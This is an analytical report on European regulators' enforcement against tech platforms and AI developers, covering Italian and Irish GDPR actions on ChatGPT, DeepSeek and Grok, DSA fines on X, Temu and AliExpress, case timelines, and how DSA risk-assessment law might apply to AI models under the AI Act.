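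The clearest recent result concerns AI agents that can read a user's email and direct messages. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected by these agents, but had dropped the plan after a few weeks of talks. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the DPC points out that the other person in a conversation probably doesn't know an agent is reading it. Several companies also made commitments about especially sensitive data, such as health records, though talks on that continue.

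The DPC is describing its own success, and outsiders cannot easily check its account because it did not name the companies or publish the commitments. It is also hard to know what the companies would have done otherwise, since firms often drop product plans. Still, stopping training before it starts avoids the problem with X in 2024, when the DPC acted after three months of posts had already been used.

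### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante used an urgent order again, this time against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. OpenAI had changed its service to get back into Italy, but DeepSeek did not. The ban was still in force in March 2026 and, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, had effectively shut DeepSeek out of the Italian market.

DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. About a dozen national authorities were investigating it in parallel by mid-2026. Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to illustrate the problem with the Rome ruling: if the company opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities fined it, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid.

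### Quick measures and full cases compared

| Action | Begun | Result | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's urgent order on ChatGPT | March 2023 | OpenAI changed the service in about a month | Lifted in April 2023 |
| Irish talks with Meta | By June 2024 | Meta paused its training plans | Training resumed, with changes, in May 2025 |
| Irish court action over Grok | August 2024 | X suspended use of the posts that month | Permanent undertaking since September 2024 |
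| Italy's urgent order on DeepSeek | January 2025 | DeepSeek largely shut out of Italy | In force in March 2026 |
| Irish request on Grok Bot | By November 2026 | X suspended the training | Suspended |
| Italy's full case against OpenAI | March 2023 | €15 million fine after 19 months | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Irish inquiry into Google's model | September 2024 | No known decision | No decision listed for 2025 |
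| Irish inquiry into Grok's training | April 2025 | None after almost 20 months | Open |
| Irish inquiry into Grok's images | February 2026 | None after more than nine months | Open |

Each quick measure in the table had some effect within weeks, while no full case has yet produced a penalty that still stands. But only one of the full cases has finished, and 19 months is fast by GDPR standards. The DPC took 43 months to complete its inquiry into TikTok's data transfers, so its Grok inquiries are not yet unusually long.

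A regulator can get a suspension without proving that the company broke the law, and the company can agree to one without admitting that it did. A full decision takes longer because its findings must hold up in court, but it shows every other developer what the law requires. No data protection authority has ruled on whether X's training on public posts was legal, although X agreed to stop using some of them more than two years ago.

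The quick measures probably worked because they affected the product itself. OpenAI lost its Italian users immediately, whereas it could contest a fine for years and keep selling. Interim measures under the AI Act would let the Commission affect products in a similar way.

Some results have lasted longer than others. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum author, OpenAI's opt-out and age checks helped to set a pattern, and regulators' pressure contributed to AI companies appointing data protection officers and publishing privacy policies for Europe. Meta's pause lasted 11 months. X's undertaking is permanent, but it covers only one set of posts, so the DPC had to start again when X found a new source of data. The companies' promises about private messages are too recent to judge.

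### Was Italy's urgent action arbitrary?

Critics questioned the ChatGPT order from the start. Three days after the order, Carlo Blengino complained that the Garante's president had signed it alone, citing extreme urgency without explaining it (quoted on an Italian mailing list by Benedetto, 2023). ChatGPT had by then been available for four months. Italy was also acting alone against a service used across Europe, so access depended on the user's country. If a dozen authorities each acted on different grounds and made different demands, a developer would struggle to satisfy them all. The Rome court raised a related concern about authorities with overlapping powers when it rejected the Garante's attempt to split the OpenAI case.

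In the Garante's defence, its full board ratified the order nine days later, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records. The Garante also had no lead authority to defer to under the GDPR, and even the Rome court accepted that it had lawfully opened its penalty case in January 2024. Even where a lead authority exists, Article 66 lets other authorities take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The fragmentation also did less harm than it might have, because OpenAI offered its new training opt-out to people across the EU.

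The complaint about missing reasons is stronger than the one about fragmentation. A regulator that shuts down a service overnight ought to explain why it cannot wait a week. Acting alone is easier to defend, because the alternative in March 2023 was to wait for the other authorities, and three years later none of them had published a decision.

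## How fast have Digital Services Act cases moved, and how have they ended?

The European Commission issued its three DSA fines 19, 24 and 28 months after opening the cases. It has also settled four cases or parts of cases, which took between 105 days and 31 months. All seven outcomes came sooner than those in the three large Irish GDPR cases, the shortest of which took 32 months. But several of the Commission's oldest DSA cases are still partly undecided, and one is almost three years old.

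### The seven outcomes

The European Commission keeps a dated list of its actions against each very large platform, last updated on 6 November 2026. The only later outcome comes from its 30 November press release, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The times below run from the opening of formal proceedings.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time taken |
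|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| AliExpress (advertising, recommendations and some risks) | 14 March 2024 | None on these points | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 | 461 days (15 months) |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 574 days (19 months) |
| TikTok (advertising archive) | 19 February 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | 655 days (22 months) |
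| X (transparency and deceptive design) | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 718 days (24 months) |
| AliExpress (illegal products) | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 858 days (28 months) |
| Meta (reporting and complaint tools) | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | 944 days (31 months) |

In the X case, the Commission took seven months to reach preliminary findings and another 17 to reach a decision. The same two stages took nine and ten months for Temu, and 15 and 13 months for AliExpress. Preliminary findings therefore tend to arrive around the middle of a case, and a company that receives them can expect to wait about another year for a decision.

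The table leaves out the time before proceedings open, which varies widely. The Commission sent its first requests for information to Temu and Shein, another online retailer, on the same day in June 2024. It opened proceedings against Temu four months later and against Shein almost 20 months later. It sent Booking.com a first request in January 2024 but did not open proceedings until October 2026.

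The Commission has opened proceedings over 12 of the 28 services now on its list of very large online platforms and search engines. It has opened none over ChatGPT or the services of Google, Amazon, Apple or Microsoft. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine only on 31 August 2026. The strictest DSA duties will start to apply to ChatGPT around the end of the year.

### The cases still open

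| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (illegal content and systemic risks) | 18 December 2023 | None | 36 months |
| TikTok (addictive design) | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | 34 months |
| Meta (under-13s and addictive design) | 16 May 2024 | 29 April and 10 July 2026 | 31 months |
| TikTok (elections) | 17 December 2024 | None identified | 24 months |
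| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos | 27 May 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 18 months |
| X (Grok and recommender systems) | 26 January 2026 | None | 10 months |
| Shein | 17 February 2026 | None | 10 months |
| Snapchat | 26 March 2026 | None | 8 months |
| Booking.com | 21 October 2026 | None | Under 2 months |

The Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok in July and November 2026, but its list does not give their subject.

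The oldest entry is the remainder of the first X case, which the Commission opened in December 2023 because it suspected X of breaching six parts of the DSA. The fine covered three of them, leaving Article 16, on how platforms handle reports of illegal content, and Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing systemic risks. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces, but it has still not issued preliminary findings on these three articles.

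The seven outcomes took 20 months on average, but this understates how long cases last because it leaves out open cases, which include some of the slowest. If the Commission had closed the three oldest open cases on 5 December 2026, the average would have risen to 24 months. Those cases will close later than that, so even 24 months is too low.

A fairer method is to follow every case the Commission had opened by a certain date. By the end of May 2024 it had opened six, counting Facebook and Instagram together. At least three of those, against X, TikTok and Meta, still had undecided parts more than 30 months later, so a whole case probably typically takes at least two and a half years to finish.

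The Commission has also tended to finish the easier parts of a case first. With X, it decided the transparency questions and left the systemic risk questions open. It settled with TikTok over advertising and with Meta over reporting tools, while both companies' cases on addictive design continue. Temu and AliExpress are exceptions, since their fines concerned risk assessments. But they sell goods, and it is easier to test whether a charger is dangerous than whether a video feed is.

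The European Commission has taken about two years to reach preliminary findings on the risks of social media: almost 24 months for TikTok's addictive design, slightly less for children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, and 26 months for those two platforms' addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations among the features in question. The Commission accuses Meta of doing very little to enforce its own minimum age in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

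In the three cases that ended in fines, the decision came 10 to 17 months after the preliminary findings. If the case on TikTok's addictive design follows that pattern, a decision would come between December 2026 and July 2027, around three years after the case opened. A settlement could come sooner, though TikTok has called the findings "entirely meritless", according to Loyens & Loeff.

### What X did wrong

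The X decision is the best public source on how the Commission builds a DSA case. The US House Judiciary Committee obtained it by subpoena and put it online in January 2026. The Commission published its own version in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

The largest part of the fine, €45 million, was for the blue checkmark. On Twitter, the mark originally meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, anyone could get the mark by paying for a subscription, but X kept the old design and the word "verified". The Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the DSA doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. But Article 25 forbids them to design interfaces that deceive people, and the Commission found that the checkmark was deceptive.

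*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes much of the evidence that X's badge was misleading. X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for the badge. A user who wanted to know what it meant had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page. X also gave paying users' replies more prominence, so other users were most likely to see people who had the badge.

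X argued that the public already knew the mark had changed its meaning, and from May to September 2025 it ran a banner on the site about its verification policy. The Commission still found in December that the breach was continuing.

Another €35 million was for failings in the public advertising archive that Article 39 requires, which is meant to let outsiders spot scams or covert political campaigns. X's tool required users to pick one advertiser, one EU country and a time period. Users could not search by what an advertisement said, who had paid for it or whom it targeted, so they could find a campaign only if they already knew who was behind it.

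The tool was also slow by design. Before delivering a report, it made the user's browser check for updates 100 times, at two seconds each, so every report took three minutes and 20 seconds, even an empty one. The archive also had large gaps. A French research institute looked in the archive for advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them. Advertisements from suspended or deleted accounts seem to have disappeared from it.

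The remaining €40 million concerned researchers' access to data. Article 40(12) entitles researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, and meet certain conditions, to get a platform's public data without undue delay. Until November 2023, X offered them little except a commercial service costing up to $5,000 and an email address it had not publicised. It then introduced an application form, but approved nobody before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. It rejected some researchers only because they were based outside the EU, even though they were studying risks inside it.

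The few who succeeded could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed. X's terms of service also banned them from scraping (collecting posts automatically from the site).

The Commission could establish most of this from outside the company. Besides questioning X, it tested X's tools itself, interviewed researchers and drew on independent studies. Fabbri points out that other researchers could in principle reproduce most of the results without confidential information. He doubts these methods would be enough to prove that TikTok's feed is addictive.

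### Why the X case took two years

The X case took surprisingly long, given how accessible the evidence was. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The Commission reached its preliminary findings after 207 days. By then it had sent X five requests for information and met with it four times.

X had until 9 August 2024 to reply. Its lawyers demanded wider access to the Commission's file, but the Commission mostly refused. The lawyers spent five days in a "data room", where outside advisers can read confidential documents under strict rules, and later received another 33 documents. The dispute delayed X's reply by about seven weeks, to 26 September, with the Commission extending the deadline twice.

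The decision came 435 days after that reply, so this last stage took up 61% of the case's length. The record contains little correspondence from this stage. In February 2025, X asked for feedback on its arguments, and the Commission answered two days later that it was still examining them. In June the Commission asked X about a change of ownership, because Musk had put X and his AI company xAI under a single parent company in March. X answered in less than three weeks.

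The Commission caused most of the 14-month delay. X did not hold it up in court, as Meta did with the Irish regulator, and the need to work out again whom to fine after the change of ownership can hardly explain so long a wait. The Commission had to write a 183-page decision and had good reason to expect an appeal. Some observers also suspected that it was waiting for trade talks with the United States to finish.

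### How the Commission set the X fine

The Commission had no guidelines for calculating DSA fines, so it borrowed its approach from antitrust law. The EU courts have accepted that, without guidelines, the Commission need only explain which factors it considered.

The Commission first assessed the nature of each breach, rating X's checkmark "particularly serious" because it deceived users directly. It rated the other two breaches "serious" because they mainly harmed researchers and others who monitor the platform. X objected that the DSA does not rank its rules by importance. The Commission replied that seriousness is a qualitative judgement and that all three breaches undermined the law.

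The Commission then considered how serious the breaches were. X had about 109 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission issued its preliminary findings, more than twice the threshold for a very large platform. X objected that counting its size against it would count against every company subject to the strictest rules. The Commission answered that X was large even among those companies, and that deception on a larger platform harms more people. The breaches had lasted at least 27 months, starting the day the rules began to apply to X, and the Commission called this a medium duration.

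When the Commission set X's fine, it found no aggravating circumstances. The only mitigating circumstance it found was that the DSA was new and this was the first non-compliance decision under it. The Commission had rejected X's complaint about a lack of legal guidance when deciding whether X broke the law, but it gave some weight to the law's newness when setting the fine. Later companies have a weaker claim to the same reduction.

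After weighing these factors, the Commission stated the three amounts without giving a starting figure, percentage or formula that another company could use to estimate its own fine.

### How the fines compare with the 6% ceiling

The amount of the 6% ceiling depends on who counts as the provider. X argued that the provider was only the Irish subsidiary, to which the Commission had addressed the original designation. The Commission instead used another idea from competition law and treated X as part of a single economic unit that Musk ultimately controls. It made the Irish subsidiary, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk himself jointly liable for the fine.

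The Commission's evidence of Musk's control included his own posts on Twitter announcing changes to the checkmark. In its preliminary findings, it had also counted SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company as part of the group.

The ceiling was therefore 6% of the turnover of everything Musk controls. X gave the Commission turnover figures only for X Holdings, and the Commission blacked them out in the decision, so outsiders cannot calculate the fines as an exact percentage of turnover. The Commission said that each fine was a relatively small share of turnover and that the fines together were below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone.

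Republicans in the US House of Representatives claimed that the fine was nearly 6% of X's global revenue, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). That could be true of X's revenue alone, but the fine would still be well below the maximum. The European Commission considers the 6% ceiling to apply to each infringement separately, so three infringements could in principle lead to fines of 18%. The Republicans' figure is about a third of that, and the fine would be a much smaller share of the combined revenue of all Musk's companies.

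The later fines are larger, but their share of turnover is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't give the company's turnover. AliExpress's fine would equal the 6% ceiling if the relevant turnover were about €9.2 billion, and Temu's €200 million fine would equal it at about €3.3 billion. Their parent groups, Alibaba and PDD Holdings, have far higher turnover, so both fines were well below the ceiling if the Commission counted turnover as it did for X.

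Both companies nevertheless called their fines disproportionate. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress did so on the day of the decision. Each of the three fines has been larger than the one before, but three fines for different breaches by companies of different sizes are too few to establish a trend. They give no sign, though, that the Commission is getting more lenient.

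### Why TikTok Lite was over in 105 days

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain with a rewards programme. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for things like gift vouchers. The Commission feared that the programme would be addictive, particularly for children, and suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk before the launch.

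The Commission sent TikTok questions on 17 April. On 22 April it opened proceedings, ordered TikTok to provide information and announced that it intended to impose interim measures suspending TikTok's rewards programme during the investigation. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. On 5 August the Commission bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to bring it back in another form.

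TikTok's case probably moved quickly mainly because the Commission threatened interim measures. Like OpenAI in Italy, TikTok risked losing its product quickly whatever it argued, so it had much less to gain from a long fight.

TikTok could also give up the programme more easily because it was only weeks old, available in two countries, and still an experiment rather than an established source of income. The Commission also wanted something simple. Anyone can check whether a rewards programme has gone, whereas a promise to make an app less addictive would need long negotiations over what to change and how to measure the effect.

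The Commission's case on TikTok's main app also concerns addictive design, and it opened two months before the TikTok Lite case. But it involves infinite scroll and personalised recommendations, which are central to TikTok's business, and it is now 34 months old.

TikTok Lite remains the only case on the Commission's list with a recorded threat of interim measures, and the Commission has never imposed any under the DSA. The 105 days are good evidence of how quickly the Commission can act on a new product that a company can do without, but a poor guide to how long an ordinary case will take.

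### Settling through commitments

The other three settlements took much longer, at 15, 22 and 31 months. The cases that ended in fines took about as long, so commitments have not saved the Commission much time.

Cases that end in commitments produce specific changes. TikTok agreed to show advertisements in its archive in full, as they appear in users' feeds, and to add search options and filters. The Commission accepted these commitments without fining TikTok. On the same day it fined X, which had faced similar complaints about its own archive, and €35 million of that fine was for the archive.

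Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has committed to cutting that to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta will also fill in the user's name and the link to the post automatically. It has four months to make the changes, so users may not see all of them until the end of March 2027, almost three years after the case opened.

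AliExpress settled part of its case by making promises about its advertising, its recommendations and some of its risk controls. The Commission's list of documents on that settlement mentions a "monitoring trustee". The Commission fined AliExpress over the rest of the case.

Loyens & Loeff advise companies to engage early to avoid a finding that they broke the law. The record gives better support for the idea that engaging can avoid a finding than for the idea that companies need to do it early. TikTok settled over advertising almost seven months after receiving preliminary findings, and Meta settled 13 months after receiving its own. A company can apparently wait to see how strong the Commission's case is and still get a deal.

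Settlements appeal to the Commission because companies that agree to them are unlikely to challenge them in court. If a company breaks its promise, the Commission can fine it without having to prove the original breach. But like the quick GDPR measures, a settlement leaves the law less clear than a decision would. Meta's two-click commitment binds only Meta, and the Commission never had to decide how many clicks the law allows.

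### Is the Commission too slow?

Nine days before the Commission fined X, Jóźwiak called the absence of any sanctions "striking" in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025). By then the Commission had sent more than 70 requests for information and opened 14 proceedings, counting Facebook and Instagram separately. The X case particularly puzzled Jóźwiak because its questions were simple compared with systemic risk and the preliminary findings were more than a year old. When the fine came, the digital rights network EDRi called it "long overdue" in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025).

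Delay is harmful because a platform can usually carry on as before until the Commission decides. For example, a decision in December 2025 came too late to help researchers who needed X's data to study the 2024 European elections.

Defenders of the Commission's pace usually point out that these were the first cases under an unfamiliar law. Jóźwiak acknowledges that the Commission had to build its enforcement team almost from scratch and gather evidence that would hold up in court. A mistake in an early case could also damage many later ones. The Commission has been far slower in other areas, taking almost seven years to reach a decision in its Google Shopping antitrust case.

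This defence is less convincing for X than for cases about children's mental health. Nobody had ever had to prove that a social network failed to assess its effect on children's mental health, so two years to reach preliminary findings is understandable. In X's case, the Commission had most of its evidence on the checkmark, the archive and data access within seven months, and described the infringements as "self-explanatory". It reached preliminary findings quickly despite the unfamiliar law, but then took 14 months to answer X's reply.

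If inexperience was the main problem, later cases should go faster, and some have. The Commission opened its Temu case more than seven months after its AliExpress case but finished it almost two months earlier, although both concerned illegal products. It reached preliminary findings against the four pornography platforms in ten months, compared with 15 for AliExpress. But its case on TikTok and elections has gone two years without an outcome. To match Temu's 19 months, the Commission would have to decide the pornography cases by the end of December 2026.

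## What makes a risk assessment unlawful?

The Commission has fined Temu and AliExpress for inadequately assessing the risks of their own services. It found that both had underestimated the risk of illegal products, based on outside tests and the companies' own documents. This approach will be harder to apply to AI models, because their worst harms may not have happened yet.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

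Under Article 34 of the DSA, a very large platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from its design, its operation or the way people use it. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article names four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content, which includes listings for illegal products
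- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections or public security
- harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The assessment must be specific to the service and consider how severe and probable each risk is. It must also examine how the platform's systems, including its recommendations, moderation and advertising, affect the risks. The company has to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over if the Commission asks.

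Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. It lists examples, such as changing a recommendation algorithm or strengthening moderation, but leaves the choice to the company.

A platform can breach either article without breaching the other, by studying a risk carefully but doing too little about it, or by having decent safeguards with no serious analysis behind them. To establish a breach of either article, the Commission has to show that the platform studied or managed the risk badly, and the presence of a single dangerous toy is not enough.

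Article 55 of the AI Act has a similar structure. The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

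### How the Commission built the Temu case

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace with about 75 million monthly users in the EU, submitted its first DSA risk assessment in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal products. It also had not properly assessed how its recommendations and the influencers it pays could spread those products further.

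The Commission needed its own estimate to show that Temu's was too low, so it hired an independent testing organisation to buy products on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, because they contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

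The Commission tested categories in which a fault can hurt somebody, such as chargers and baby toys, and its press release gives no exact percentages. The tests therefore do not show that most products on Temu are illegal. But a marketplace that assesses its risks carefully would presumably start with the same categories, so a large error there is good evidence that Temu was not careful.

The Commission could establish the other two faults mostly from documents: Temu's 2024 assessment, an interim one from 2025 and Temu's answers to two requests for information. Article 34 requires an assessment to be specific to the service, and one that describes the whole industry plainly is not. The article also requires platforms to examine their recommender systems, which include the one Temu uses.

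The European consumer organisation BEUC helped start the case by filing complaints against Temu in May 2024, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). In tests that BEUC published in February 2025, some toys contained phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, at up to 240 times the legal limit.

Catalina Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that this was the first time the Commission had treated influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34. In her view, a marketplace must show that it understands and controls the consequences of its operations even when those consequences occur on other companies' platforms.

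The Commission based the fine on the nature and duration of the breach and the number of users affected. It called the failure to assess risks properly "particularly serious" because risk assessment is a cornerstone of the DSA. In the X case, it used that description only for the deceptive checkmark, not for the advertising archive. The Commission therefore considers a poor risk assessment more serious than a poor advertising archive.

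Temu objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. This objection has some merit, since companies usually get better at a new task. But the duty applied in full from the start, and the Commission evidently did not think a first attempt should be exempt from punishment. AI developers, who are now writing their first assessments under Article 55, should not count on an exemption either.

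Temu's action plan gives some idea of what the Commission wants instead. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will carry out an analysis tailored to its platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk. It will also examine the limits of its moderation and how sellers use its features to promote illegal goods. Commission officials expect a "state-of-the-art risk assessment", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026). The AI Act also uses the phrase "state of the art" for model evaluations.

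### What AliExpress got wrong

The AliExpress decision covers both articles. The Commission again tested the service itself, this time by checking products that AliExpress recommended and advertised, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. But many of its findings concern the company's safeguards. AliExpress had not adequately assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal ones.

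Quartz (2026) reports that the platform had also judged its moderation by a single number. This can easily be misleading. For example, a marketplace could remove 99% of the illegal products it detects and still miss most of the illegal products on its site.

AliExpress breached Article 35 by leaving some illegal products online for weeks after detecting them and not properly applying its own penalties to sellers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). Sellers could also get around its controls and list products that it later removed as counterfeit.

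These findings are probably more useful to AI developers than the charger example. Developers often argue that their models are safe to release because filters will block dangerous requests or because the models are trained to refuse them. AliExpress made a similar argument about its detection system. The Commission answered that a company must test its safeguards before relying on them in an assessment.

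The Commission calculated AliExpress's fine in much the same way as Temu's, and again called the breaches particularly serious. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission counted the infringements as lasting until at least June 2025, when it issued its preliminary findings. The Commission treated the newness of the DSA as a mitigating factor, as it had with X.

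AliExpress's fine was 2.75 times Temu's, although AliExpress had only about 40% more monthly users in the EU. Two other differences may explain much of the gap. AliExpress breached two articles, and its breach could have lasted longer. Its duties began in August 2023, about 22 months before its preliminary findings in June 2025. Temu's duties began more than a year later, about ten months before its own preliminary findings. The companies' turnover may also have mattered.

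Jahangir quotes AliExpress as saying that it invests "substantial resources" in risk assessment and product safety. That may well be true, but Article 35 requires the measures to work. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said "Scale is not an excuse" in the Commission's announcement, rejecting another possible defence.

### The preliminary findings of 2026

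The Commission has used the same two articles in several cases it has not yet decided, so the companies may still change its mind.

Temu's fine covered only its risk assessment, but on 17 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that its measures against illegal products were also inadequate. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it gets. It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but doesn't prioritize them for physical checks. Its listings have grown faster than its number of human moderators, and a seller who loses one shop can keep selling through another.

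The complaint about high-risk categories is the most revealing of these. Temu had correctly identified which products were high-risk but treated them much like any others, so the Commission could cite Temu's own classification as evidence against it.

The Commission did something similar with Meta on 3 December 2026, in preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It said millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to make it look as if they had made money from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent website that could ask for their payment details.

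According to the European Commission, Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how severe this risk was, or looked closely enough at tactics that scammers used repeatedly. Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual assessments, but the risk had stayed largely unchanged. The Commission took this as evidence that Meta had not learned from experience. It also accused Meta of doing too little to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and of giving users inadequate tools to report them.

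The evidence came from public sources, Meta's replies to requests for information, internal responses and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. The Commission suggested remedies including checks on advertisers' identities, better training for human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays the Associated Press.

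These findings came three days after Meta settled over its tools for reporting illegal content. Both are part of proceedings the Commission opened in April 2024. The settlement evidently did not protect Meta on scam advertisements, even though the complaint includes reporting tools.

The findings on addictive design, against TikTok in February and Meta in July, require a different kind of proof. The Commission accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night, and of offering screen-time reminders that users could easily dismiss. It therefore has to prove that TikTok had warning signs and did not take them seriously, which is difficult but much easier than proving that infinite scroll made a particular child ill.

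The April findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram rely partly on Meta's own minimum age, so the Commission can compare the company's rule with what happens in practice without first settling the age at which social media becomes safe.

### Why Grok matters

A company can also err by leaving something out of its assessment. Suzanne Vergnolle, a French law scholar, has reported that none of X's three annual risk assessments covered Grok. X could hardly have included the chatbot in the first, due in the summer of 2023, because xAI didn't release it until that November. The other two omissions are harder to excuse, because X had built Grok into its platform and Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" as well as the service itself.

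The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation system on 26 January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot. It is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it did so before the launch. Article 34's rule about new features matters because an annual assessment may come months too late. If X did not assess Grok before the launch, the Commission would not have to show that an assessment was inadequate.

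An omission may be easy to prove, but that has not yet led to a quick result in the Grok investigation. The European Commission's list of cases showed no further step by 6 November 2026.

The DSA covers Grok only as a part of X, whereas the AI Act applies to the underlying model wherever people use it. The two laws overlap when a model is built into a very large platform. According to a recital in the AI Act (part of its explanatory introduction), the Commission should then presume that the corresponding AI Act duties are met, because the DSA's risk rules already apply. The presumption does not hold if the model turns out to pose significant risks that the DSA does not cover. It would also make little sense to apply the presumption to a model that the platform had left out of its risk assessment.

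The same recital may soon matter to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is about to become subject to Article 34. A DSA assessment of ChatGPT would cover issues such as illegal content and users' mental health. It would be less likely to cover whether the underlying model could help somebody build a biological weapon, so OpenAI will probably still need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

### Could the Commission prove the same thing about an AI model?

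Most of the faults that the Commission has found or alleged under the DSA have a plausible equivalent in AI development.

| Fault | Example under the DSA | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Generic evidence | Temu relied on information about online shopping in general | Citing research on other models without testing its own |
| Missing factor | Temu did not properly assess its recommendations and influencers | Testing a model alone, but not with the tools that customers connect to it |
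| Untested safeguards | AliExpress overestimated its detection system | Relying on filters that users can easily get around |
| Poor measurement | AliExpress judged its moderation by one number | Relying on one benchmark score |
| Missing product | X left Grok out, according to Vergnolle | Leaving out a major new version or feature |
| Known risk left alone | Meta's assessments identified scam advertisements for four years (preliminary finding) | Reporting the same weakness in one model after another |

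The Commission could find several of these faults by reading the developer's documents, and would not need to show that the model had hurt anyone. Article 55 covers "possible" risks, and Temu's breach was failing to assess its risks, not selling the chargers.

In practice, though, the Commission had evidence of harm or danger in its strongest DSA cases. It could count faulty chargers to show that Temu's risk estimate was too low. If an AI developer concludes that its model gives a terrorist little useful help, the Commission has nothing similar to count. Nobody may have tried to use the model for an attack, and any attempt may have failed for other reasons. The Commission can't wait for a successful attack either, because the law is meant to prevent one.

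The alternative is to test the model, but the results depend heavily on how the testers ask, what tools they give the model and how long they keep trying. It is strong evidence if the Commission's testers find a dangerous ability that the developer missed, but the model may still have one if they find nothing. The developer may also have the only copies of some evidence, such as results from a version without safeguards, so the Commission would depend more on the developer's cooperation than it did on Temu's when it bought toys from the site.

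The Commission also has no agreed standard to test models against. EU law limits how much of a given chemical a toy may contain, but it doesn't specify how much help with a cyberattack makes a model too dangerous. Even if the Commission proved that a model has a certain ability, it would still have to argue that the developer was wrong to call the risk acceptable.

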